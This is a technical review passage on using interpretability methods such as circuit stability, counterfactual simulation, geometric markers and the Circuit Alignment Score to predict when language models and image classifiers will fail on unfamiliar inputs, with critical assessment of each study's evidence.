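Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the connections by their scores for each and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Circuit stability is the average of these correlations over pairs of subtasks, with more weight on common subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the averages. One drawback is that the rank correlation includes every connection, so reordering thousands of unimportant ones can affect it more than reordering the few that matter.

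The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, which has about 79,000 such connections. The two numbers had one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. Sun estimated the scores with a form of attribution patching and linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a rank correlation of at least 0.6. This produced roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
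- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

With a threshold of 0.4 all 64 subtasks formed one family, so the circuits also had a good deal in common.

Since a + b equals b + a, a model with a general method for addition should not need different circuits depending on whether the longer number comes first. Gemma's circuits suggest that it lacks such a method, and so does its accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. It got 70% right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first.

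Gemma solved 48% of sums with two seven-digit numbers but only 22% of those with a six-digit number followed by a seven-digit one, even though these problems are shorter. The families also help to explain this gap, because the two subtasks belong to different ones. Comparing their circuits would have given some warning that accuracy on one subtask might not carry over to the other.

It would not have shown which was harder, or by how much. Some subtasks in different families had almost the same accuracy. For example, accuracy was 71% for a one-digit number plus an eight-digit number and 69% for the reverse. Sun argues that accuracy declines predictably within a family, and fits curves that account for more than 99% of the variation in two families. But each curve has three adjustable parameters and only eight points to fit, so almost any smooth decline would give a similar result.

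In another experiment, different circuits were sometimes a good sign. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses don't change the answer in expressions that contain only "not", such as "not (True)". The model still used different circuits when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the answer when an expression also contains "and". For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The model also used different circuits for these expressions, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

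To interpret a change of circuit, we therefore have to know whether the change in the input should matter. The answer is obvious for digits and number words, but it may not be for less artificial tasks, where people may disagree about which differences between two situations are relevant.

Sun also found that prompting two larger models to reason step by step made them judge statements about sports more accurately and made their circuits more stable. Because Sun divided these examples at random instead of by kind, the higher stability shows that the measured circuit varied less from sample to sample, not that the models used one method for different kinds of question.

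Sun's method gives the same forecast for every problem in a subtask. A developer might use it to decide not to rely on Gemma for sums whose numbers differ in length, but couldn't use it to identify which 48% of the seven-digit sums the model will get right. De Varda's loading can rank those sums, but only after the model has answered them. Sun also compares families of circuits with patterns of accuracy in a single model, without testing how well stability predicts accuracy on held-out subtasks. De Varda and colleagues report a measure of success for each of their models, which makes their claim and its limits easier to assess.

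## Checking whether the model computes the right intermediate step

Huang and colleagues test what a model computes, which loading can't show. They start from a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the model computes and its answer depends on. They then check whether the model computes that variable in the usual way on a new input, regardless of which units are active.

In the price task, the model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." All prices lie between $0 and $20.

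### Locating a causal variable

The researchers first need an algorithm that the model might be using. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research:

- The lower check passes if the item costs more than the lower bound.
- The upper check passes if the item costs less than the upper bound.
- The answer is "yes" if both checks pass, and "no" otherwise.

The two checks are the causal variables. To find where the model represents them, the researchers use interchange interventions, which copy a variable from one run of the model into another. If they have found the right place, the model's answer should change exactly when the algorithm predicts it will.

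Suppose prompt A has a $7 item and bounds of $5 and $10. Both checks pass, so the answer is "yes". Prompt B has a $6 item and bounds of $8 and $12. Only the upper check passes, so the answer is "no". Copying the lower check from B into A should change A's answer to "no", but copying the upper check should make no difference because it passes in both prompts.

This is a form of activation patching, but a variable may be spread across many units that also do other things. Huang and colleagues therefore copy directions in the model's activity instead of whole units. They find the directions with a method called distributed alignment search:

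patched activity = (I − WᵀW)a + WᵀWb

Here a and b are the model's activity on prompts A and B, at one layer and one position, and the rows of W are the directions. WᵀWb is the part of B's activity that lies along those directions, and (I − WᵀW)a is the part of A's activity that lies outside them. Training adjusts W until the patched runs give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Training used 10,000 pairs of prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

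Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the patched answer matches the algorithm's prediction. For the price task, one direction was enough for each check. Both directions were at the whole-number part of the item's price, with the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12.

### Counterfactual simulation

Once they have located the variables, the researchers can test a new input. Suppose the prices are now in lira, the item costs ₤9, the bounds are ₤12 and ₤18, and the model answers "no". Counterfactual simulation works like this:

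1. Work out what the answer implies about the checks. "No" implies that exactly one check failed, since a price can't be both below the lower bound and above the upper one.
2. Copy the lower check from the lira prompt into familiar prompts on which both checks pass, and see whether their answers change from "yes" to "no".
3. Do the same with the upper check.
4. If copying one of the checks reliably changes the answers to "no", conclude that the model probably reached its own "no" in the usual way.

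If the model had answered "yes", the researchers would copy each check into familiar prompts that fail only that check. Both copies should then change the answer to "yes".

The score for the new input is

score = familiar prompts that give the expected answer / familiar prompts tried

If 18 of 20 familiar prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. The familiar prompts differ in their other details, so a high score means the variable determines the answer regardless of those details. If the lira signs had caused the model to output "no" for some unrelated reason, the copied checks would be less likely to produce "no" in other prompts.

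The method doesn't require the right answer to the new question or any examples of the model's mistakes. But because it starts from the model's own answer, it can give a wrong answer a high score when the model misreads the input. Suppose the item costs ₤15 and the model reads this as ₤5. The lower check fails, the model wrongly answers "no", and copying the failed check into familiar prompts produces "no" there too. The score is high because the model computed the check correctly from the wrong number.

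### Value probing

Value probing takes less compute and doesn't require copying anything into other runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar inputs to identify the variable's value, such as whether the lower check passes, from the model's activity. The score for a new input is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests that the variable has a clear value, while 0.55 suggests that the activity lies close to the boundary between "passes" and "fails".

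A value can be clear and still be wrong, so value probing also misses misread prices. A linear classifier can also give very high confidence scores to activity unlike anything in its training data, so a high score is less reliable on unusual inputs.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Besides the price task, they used four others:

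- Name the person who receives an object in a sentence. The variable is whether that person's name came first or second.
- Name the country a city is in. The variable is the country.
- Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option.
- Obey an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from. The variable is whether to refuse.

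They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve the task, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They then measured how well each method distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The table gives the AUC for each method. For each shift, it shows the best of four confidence scores and the better of two ordinary probes. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The researchers trained the probes on familiar inputs to recognise right answers, using activity from either the last token of the prompt or places with no role in the algorithm.

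| Task and change | Accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira signs | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Prices: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Recipient: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | >0.99 |
| Recipient: reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Country: labels in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
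| Country: examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exams: new option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Exams: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

(For Suriname, the main results list an accuracy of 78%, but the AUCs match the appendix's results for Suriname, where accuracy is 72%.)

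Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. Its average AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the best single confidence score or ordinary probe. Using the best of these alternatives in each setting would have averaged 0.80, but that requires knowing which one to use. In two of the eight settings, prices with typos and the reworded Harry Potter question, counterfactual simulation's lead was smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

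Counterfactual simulation has the clearest advantage when other methods fail on new inputs. On price questions with dollar signs, an ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.96 and counterfactual simulation had 0.91. Changing to lira signs reduced the probe's AUC to 0.63 but left counterfactual simulation at 0.86. The probe evidently relied on cues that were only useful for the familiar format.

In the country task, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depended on the size of the shift. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city in another. When the examples were Vietnamese, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had AUCs of 0.93. When the examples were Surinamese, accuracy fell by 18 points and the AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at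 0.93. Confidence may therefore be enough for mild shifts.

Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, but only when measured on the tokens that contained the answer. On the reworded question, the same measure was no better than guessing. On the exam questions with new labels, all the methods did about equally well, and on familiar exam questions confidence was slightly ahead, at 0.81 to 0.79. The algorithm for the exams covers only how the model selects an option, not the law or algebra needed to know which option is right, so it is not surprising that checking it adds little.

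These AUCs come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in practice wrong answers may be much rarer. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, then at an AUC of 0.86, catching 80% of the wrong answers means also flagging about a quarter of the right ones. With lira signs, where the model is right 91% of the time, about three in four of the flagged answers would be right.

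### What the method costs

The main limitation is that researchers have to know the algorithm. For the price task, anyone who can write the algorithm down can also calculate the right answer without looking inside the model. The method is more useful when people know the general form of the computation but not the answers, such as when the model maps a city to its country.

A very simple algorithm may sometimes be enough. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to a model that judges whether programs are correct. The algorithm's only variable is the model's yes-or-no verdict, so the method doesn't require knowing how the model reaches it. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures how strong an internal intervention must be to change the model's answer, which can be done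 without an algorithm. On average, right answers took stronger interventions to change than wrong ones, for every model and set of questions tested.

Locating a variable accurately doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Huang and colleagues found that AUC generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy, but some locations in the early layers strongly affected the answer yet poorly predicted whether it was right. They think the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake, just as a model can identify Hamlet's country and then fail to name its capital.

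Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model once for each token of an answer and repeats this for every familiar prompt. For the price task, the researchers used up to 98 tokens of each answer. With 20 familiar prompts, checking one answer of that length would take 1,960 runs. They did not try the method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 because it would have taken too much computation.

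By contrast, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes a small add-on that uses the model's internal activity as it writes to predict whether its answer is correct, with almost no extra computation. It also works on larger versions of the same model without retraining. Like ordinary probes, it learns which activity tends to accompany right answers, so it could have the same trouble they do when the inputs change.

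### Does a predictive feature have to cause the behaviour?

Huang and colleagues conclude from their results that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. Li and colleagues dispute the importance of causality because some attention heads in their bracket models predicted the nesting rule without seeming to support it. Kaufmann and colleagues had already used the early version of the bracket experiment to argue that causal interventions are not the only way to explain behaviour.

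Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics. Red hair can help predict how someone will respond to painkillers, but dyeing it would not change the response. They also point out that interventions can mislead, since editing one gene may disrupt unrelated processes.

The fairest test of causality in Huang's data compares the same type of probe at different locations in the model. Probes trained where the model represents the causal variable had an average AUC of 0.78 on the shifted inputs, while probes trained on activity with no role in the algorithm averaged 0.68. The causal location did better in seven of the ten settings, but worse on the reworded recipient question (0.67 against 0.75). This supports the claim that causal features are more reliable on average, but not that they are the only reliable ones.

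Much of the disagreement comes from what the two groups compared. Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model, while Li and colleagues compared different models on the same inputs. Suppose the training that leads a model to nest brackets also tends to produce a certain attention head. The head's presence then helps identify the models that nest, even if the head plays no part in nesting. But its presence can't help predict which strings a particular model will get wrong, because the model has the same head for every string.

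The correlations that the two methods rely on can also fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues measure the heads only on familiar strings, so a change in the strings can't distort the measurement. Huang and colleagues have to measure each feature on the new input, where an accidental correlation between the feature and right answers may no longer hold. Li's predictor may instead become less reliable when the models are trained differently, and its AUC did fall on models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay.

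This doesn't settle the whole dispute, partly because the two groups test causality differently. Huang and colleagues replace a variable's value and check for a specific change in the answer, whereas Li and colleagues ablate a head by flattening its attention and check whether the model follows the rule less often. A head that works against the rule still has a causal effect, though not the expected one. Where ablation changed almost nothing, as in the question-forming models, backup components could have hidden an effect. Li and colleagues consider a negative ablation result weak evidence against a mechanism. Their experiments don't show whether a predictive feature can have no effect at all on the behaviour it predicts.

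### Using a mechanism to find inputs that mislead the model

Counterfactual simulation can assess an answer only after the model has given it. Knowing the mechanism can also help researchers predict which inputs will cause mistakes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of prediction for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic.

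Researchers studied how a language model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to keep track of the number of characters in the current line. Some attention heads attend to the previous line break, which helps the model count the characters since then. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. The model starts a new line if the next word is too long to fit. When the researchers replaced the internal count with a different one, the model's decision changed to match.

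The researchers then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text, including git diffs, which are records of changes to code. In these diffs, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead. This symbol separates parts of a diff, so it can make sense to start counting there. The researchers suspected that "@@" would also draw these heads' attention away from the line break in ordinary prose, where the symbol has no such meaning.

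In one test prompt, the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit on the line, and the model gave a line break a 79% probability. When the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the length of the line, the attention heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break.

To check whether this was just a reaction to strange text, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were also associated with code or with separating pieces of text. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when it had to identify the shorter of two pieces of text.

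This is good evidence that failures can be predicted from the mechanism, because the researchers chose "@@" for its effect on the heads before they knew its effect on the answer. But they tested the 180 strings in a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. The work also draws on both sides of the causality dispute, since interventions confirmed the counting mechanism, while observing where the heads attended in other text suggested its weakness.

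A comparison of components would probably have missed the problem, since the heads whose attention was diverted belong to the usual circuit. Counterfactual simulation might have missed it too. If "@@" makes the model miscount and the model then uses the wrong count in the usual way, copying that count into familiar prompts would produce the expected answer, as with the misread price.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't realised that they needed to separate the length of the current line from the width of the earlier ones. They succeeded after decomposing the model's activity into sparse features, which doesn't require naming the quantities in advance. They recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, since the mechanisms are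 likely to be clearer. The approach is therefore harder to apply to tasks that a model does unreliably, where predictions of failure would be most useful.

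## Ranking image classifiers before they meet a new kind of image

De Varda and colleagues could compare only 13 language models, so their comparison was imprecise. Image classifiers take less compute to train, so researchers can train dozens and try to predict which will do best on a kind of image absent from the training data. They compute a score from each classifier's internals, measure its accuracy on the new images, and calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the accuracies. If the correlation is high, developers could use the score to choose a classifier before they have the new images, or at least before anyone has labelled them.

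A common test is PACS, a collection of images from seven classes, such as dogs, horses and guitars. Each class appears in four styles, called domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a classifier on three domains and test it on the fourth, leaving out each domain in turn. The test images can look very different from the training images. For example, a sketch of a dog has no colour, no fur and usually no background.

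Validation accuracy, which is accuracy on spare images from the training domains, is the baseline that a score based on internals has to beat. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their DomainBed test suite to compare training methods, training 45,900 networks on PACS and six other datasets. When they chose each method's settings by validation accuracy, the networks were about two percentage points less accurate on new domains than when they chose by accuracy on the new domain itself. Even a perfect score would therefore have gained only about two points for choosing settings within one method, but there is more to gain when the candidates differ more widely.

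### Comparing patterns of activity

The oldest scores of this kind compare patterns of activity and ignore the connections that produce them. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activity on the same images, one for each of the two layers. Each table has a row for each image and a column for each unit, with the unit's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activity has no linear relation.

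A small example uses four pictures: a dog facing left, a dog facing right, a horse facing left and a horse facing right. Layer X has one unit, with activity 1, 1, −1 and −1, which separates dogs from horses. Layer Y has an identical unit and a second one, with activity 1, −1, 1 and −1, which separates left from right. The numerator of CKA is 4² + 0² = 16, and the denominator is the product of ‖XᵀX‖ = 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √32 ≈ 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71. It is below 1 because only Y represents the direction the animals face.

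Two related measures for comparing a pair of layers are SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA reduces each layer to its main directions of variation, then measures how strongly the best-matching directions correlate. RSA measures how different a layer's activity is for every pair of images, then correlates these differences across the two layers.

Two classifiers can have similar activity even if they compute it differently. Suppose each has a "dog" unit in its last layer, but one unit detects fur and the other detects the outline of the body. Nearly every photograph of a dog shows both, so the units respond alike to photographs and CKA is close to 1. On sketches, the unit that relies on fur stops working. Comparing activity on sketches would reveal the difference, but a developer who has only photographs can't do that.

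### Geometric markers from familiar images

Activity may still help predict performance even if it doesn't identify the computation. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare this to cholesterol, which researchers linked to heart disease well before they worked out the biology. They look for markers they can calculate from familiar images alone.

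Their markers describe the cloud of points that images of one class form in the activity of a network's last layer before classification. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network squeezes a class together without making it easier to separate from others. The theory behind the markers connects them in one formula:

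N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension, Ψ the utility and R the spread of each cloud relative to its distance from the origin. N is the number of random dimensions in which the classes have an even chance of being separable, so a lower N means easier separation. With two classes, Ψ = 0.9 and R = 1, lowering D from 10 to 8 lowers N from 11.1 to 8.9. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to tell apart.

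Chou and colleagues found the opposite for new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten types of object, using many training settings. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on pictures not used in training. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer activity to recognise the 100 classes of another dataset. Networks with lower dimension and utility were generally less accurate on the new classes, while accuracy on the original classes was a weak and inconsistent guide. Chou and colleagues suggest that the compressed networks had specialised too much, relying on a few features that happened to be enough for the original ten classes.

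This ranking only works for networks that have learned their task about equally well, since untrained networks also have a high dimension but generalise badly.

Chou and colleagues then tried the markers on 20 published architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train them. When one set had clearly higher dimension and utility, they predicted it would do better on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions. For one RegNet model, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lowered dimension from 10.5 to 8.8. Its accuracy at identifying types of aircraft fell from 41.8% to 28.0%, as predicted.

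Overall, the markers were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy, which always picks the newer weights, was right 37% of the time. Always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 cases, or 67%. The markers' seven extra successes all come from a Wide ResNet, the only architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. The comparison is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse features for other tasks, but much weaker evidence that the markers can identify when this happens.

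Other geometric markers and pairs of markers scored between 62% and 76%, so this pair isn't special. The markers estimate how useful a network's features will be for training a new classifier, which is different from how accurately the network will classify sketches. A change of style like the one in PACS requires no new classifier. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and added noise, fog or pixelation to the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

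### Circuit scores that use unlabelled new images

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, use circuits instead of activity patterns. They study vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. They extract a circuit from the causal interactions between a model's internal representations and derive two scores from it for different purposes.

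Developers can use Dependency Depth Bias to compare several models on the same new kind of image and choose one before deployment. Circuit Shift Score is used after deployment to predict how well a single model will do under different distribution shifts. Both are meant for developers who have images of the new kind but no labels for them. Across several tasks, Dependency Depth Bias improved the correlation with actual performance by an average of 13.4% over existing label-free measures such as confidence, and Circuit Shift Score improved it by 34.1%.

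Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) included both scores in a larger comparison in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) On PACS, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.89 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.98 for Circuit Shift Score. According to the paper, however, Circuit Shift Score is calibrated on validation data that covers the new conditions. That may be reasonable when monitoring a model already in use, but a developer with no sketches to calibrate on could not reproduce the 0.98.

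### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee and colleagues propose a score that measures how much a classifier reuses its circuits across the domains it was trained on, so it needs no images from the new domain. The idea is that a classifier that processes dogs the same way in photographs and paintings will probably do so in sketches too. This approach uses circuits less directly than de Varda's, which compared circuits for the familiar format with those for the new one.

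Each classifier starts as a network already trained on ImageNet, whose parameters stay fixed. The researchers insert small trainable modules, called adapters, at three points, most of them late in the network. They then proceed as follows:

1. Train the adapters and the final classification layer on the available domains.
2. For each class in each domain, set one adapter unit at a time to zero and measure how much the score for the right class changes. Keep the 30 units with the largest effects in each adapter.
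3. Set each of these units to zero again and measure how much the chosen units in the next adapter change. Draw a connection wherever the change exceeds a small threshold.
4. Compare the resulting circuits by counting the small tree-shaped patterns of connections that they share, scaled so that identical circuits score 1.

For vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads. Suppose we do this for two classes and get the following similarities:

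| | Dog circuit on cartoons | Horse circuit on cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog circuit on photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse circuit on photographs | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes:

CAS = (0.8 + 0.7)/2 − (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

The subtraction deals with a problem that Li and Subramani found in language models, where circuits for unrelated tasks share many components. If the circuit for dogs in photographs resembles every circuit for cartoons, its resemblance to the circuit for cartoon dogs means little.

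CAS can fall in two ways. If the same-class similarities drop to 0.5 and 0.4, the classifier has started to process each animal differently in different styles, which Banerjee and colleagues call drift, and CAS falls to 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. If the cross-class similarities rise to 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the classifier has started to process dogs and horses alike, which they call entanglement, and CAS again falls to 0.20. Finding out which classes are likely to cause trouble therefore requires the whole table. To score a classifier, the researchers average CAS over all pairs of training domains.

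### Three conditions and a theorem about rankings

Banerjee and colleagues argue that a score must meet three conditions to predict accuracy on new domains from a trained model alone:

- It can detect a change in the connections between units even when the resulting activity stays the same.
- It treats similarity within a class differently from similarity between classes.
- It never rises when same-class similarity falls and cross-class similarity grows.

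They prove that a score that breaks one of these conditions will sometimes fail to distinguish stable circuits from unstable ones, or will put them in the wrong order. CKA and SVCCA meet none of the conditions, and RSA partly meets the one about classes. But the proofs are about the stability of circuits, not accuracy. Validation accuracy doesn't measure circuits, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new PACS domains.

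To connect circuits to accuracy, the researchers argue that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable circuits. Here they count circuits as stable even if they differ by harmless rerouting, in which different units do the same job. But their proof of the first condition uses the same kind of rerouting as its example of an unstable circuit, so the two proofs are inconsistent. Evidence from language models suggests that such rerouting is often harmless, as when backup heads take over from the usual ones.

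The argument about perfect classifiers also assumes that any two domains share some possible images for every class. This is doubtful for photographs and sketches, and Banerjee and colleagues themselves measured almost no overlap between the two.

Another theorem concerns how many domains the score needs. Suppose one classifier has a higher CAS than another on average over all possible domains. The chance that a sample of M domains puts them in the wrong order is at most

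σ² / (M × m²)

where m is the true difference between their average scores and σ is how much that difference typically varies from domain to domain. If both are 0.10, three domains give a limit of 1/3 and five give 1/5. If m is only 0.05 and σ stays at 0.10, the limit for three domains is 1.33, which says nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. The theorem also requires the domains to be independent random samples, whereas the designers of PACS chose four particular styles.

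The same guarantee would hold for an average of almost any score, including CKA. It ensures that the ranking by CAS stabilizes as the number of domains grows, but that ranking may not match the ranking by accuracy. To link the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a classifier with higher accuracy always has a higher average CAS. They say that they have not proved this and that it holds only approximately, so the case for CAS depends on the experiments.

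### Results for 48 classifiers

The main experiment used 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation (measures against overfitting). One method was ordinary training, which minimises average error. The other three, IRM, CORAL and DANN, are different ways of trying to make a network's features work the same way in every domain. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and accuracy on the PACS domain left out of training.

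| Domain left out | CAS | CKA | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Art paintings | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Cartoons | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Sketches | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

CKA was nearly as good as CAS for photographs but much worse for the other styles. With 48 classifiers, correlations as low as those for SVCCA and RSA are hard to distinguish from zero.

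The activity measures may not have had a fair test. Banerjee and colleagues say in one part of the paper that they applied them to the last layer's activity, and in another that they applied them to a numerical summary of the circuits. CKA also needs the same images in both tables, and a photograph of a dog has no natural match among the cartoons. The researchers don't explain how they paired the images, and a poor pairing would lower CKA even if the classifier worked well.

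Validation accuracy is the more important alternative to CAS because it is easy to measure. CAS beat its correlation of 0.73 on PACS and also did better on two harder datasets. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, the correlation was 0.82 for CAS and 0.68 for validation accuracy. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, the reported correlations are 0.79 for CAS and 0.62 for validation accuracy, although the six separate CAS correlations average only 0.76. The practical gain was smaller than these figures might suggest, since a developer who wanted to be sure of including the best classifier for cartoons would have had to test the top five by CAS or the top seven by validation accuracy.

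Discovered circuits can change when a few examples change, so the researchers also compared circuits from separate samples of the same domain. On PACS, circuits from the same domain differed by 0.10 on average, while those from different domains differed by 0.50, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the differences that CAS measures.

The researchers also used an image generator to blend painting and photographic styles in varying proportions. As the images moved away from the painting style, CAS relative to paintings fell steadily for all four architectures.

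### What the score needs

CAS requires labelled images to locate the circuit for each class, as well as trained adapters, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as a prediction from a model's weights alone. A developer with a finished classifier would have to add adapters first, and would then be scoring a modified model. Within the fixed network, the circuits include only some attention heads and omit most of the early processing of lines and textures.

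The labelled images must come from several domains. With only one, there is nothing to compare, and the rank correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, well below that of validation accuracy. A developer with several domains could also leave one out, retrain the classifier and test it on that domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings this way, it worked less well than validation accuracy on several datasets. Banerjee and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, though it uses the same data as CAS and directly tests how a classifier performs on a new domain.

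The headline correlation of 0.88 is the best result among the settings the researchers tried. Keeping 5 units per adapter instead of 30 gave 0.71, and keeping 164 gave 0.83. The best number of units was 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet, and finding that number requires knowing the accuracies that the score is supposed to predict. With one of the other two methods of comparing circuits, the correlation on PACS was 0.75, hardly better than with validation accuracy. Most settings still did better than validation accuracy, so tuning probably accounts for only part of CAS's advantage.

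### Which accuracies did the score predict?

A rank correlation between scores and accuracies means little unless both come from the same classifiers. Banerjee and colleagues write that they trained each classifier on three domains and tested it on the fourth, but in a footnote they cite the public DomainBed repository as the source of the true accuracies.

The DomainBed repository could not have supplied results for most of the 48 classifiers. Its documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *DomainBed*, lists implementations based on two sizes of ResNet, and 36 of the classifiers have other architectures. Even the ResNet results would come from different models, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained the whole network, while Banerjee and colleagues trained only adapters and the final layer.

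The training methods also rank differently. In the new experiment, ordinary training gave the lowest accuracies and IRM the highest. In the original DomainBed results for PACS, ordinary training scored higher than IRM, averaging 85.7% to IRM's 84.4%, and *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) lists later figures of 85.5% and 83.5%. This suggests that the accuracies behind the rank correlations did not come from the repository. The footnote may apply only to the statistic it is attached to, the average error in percentage points. For CAS this error was 2.14 points. Converting a score between −1 and 1 into a percentage requires some known accuracies, and the researchers don't explain how they did it.

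In the tests of different settings, average accuracy on the new domain rises from 68.4% when the circuits keep 5 units per adapter to 78.2% when they keep 164. The researchers choose the units after training, so the choice can't affect the whole classifier's accuracy, and these figures are probably the accuracies of circuits run without the rest of the network. At the standard setting of 30 units the average is 77.8%, close to the maximum, so the ranking might change little if whole classifiers were measured instead. But isolated circuits can do much better than the models they come from, as with GPT-2's circuit for repeated names, so only the measured accuracy of each whole classifier would show whether the ranking holds.

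Even if all the accuracies are right, CAS may partly reflect how a classifier was trained. IRM, CORAL and DANN all encourage a network to treat different domains alike, which is also what CAS measures, and in this experiment they gave better accuracy than ordinary training. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because CAS also ranked classifiers trained with the same method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. But those classifiers differed in architecture, which a developer would also know. Banerjee and colleagues did not test how well architecture and training method alone would predict accuracy. Training settings alone were a strong predictor in the bracket experiment, though. Some IRM classifiers with similar CAS also differed in accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points when tested on DomainNet's quick drawings.

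## Scoring how unfamiliar an input looks from inside the model

The Circuit Alignment Score needs a circuit for every class, but other methods don't need circuits. Researchers record a model's activity on familiar inputs, then measure how unusual its activity on a new input is compared with that record. They don't have to know how the model does the task or what the correct answer for the new input is.

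A high score is a warning that earlier tests of the model may not apply to this input. It is much less clear that a high score means the model will handle the input badly.

### Monitors for image classifiers

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early monitor of this kind with self-driving cars in mind. Many networks have units that output zero unless their input is positive, so each unit is either on or off for a given image. The monitor works like this:

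1. Run the trained classifier on its training images and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
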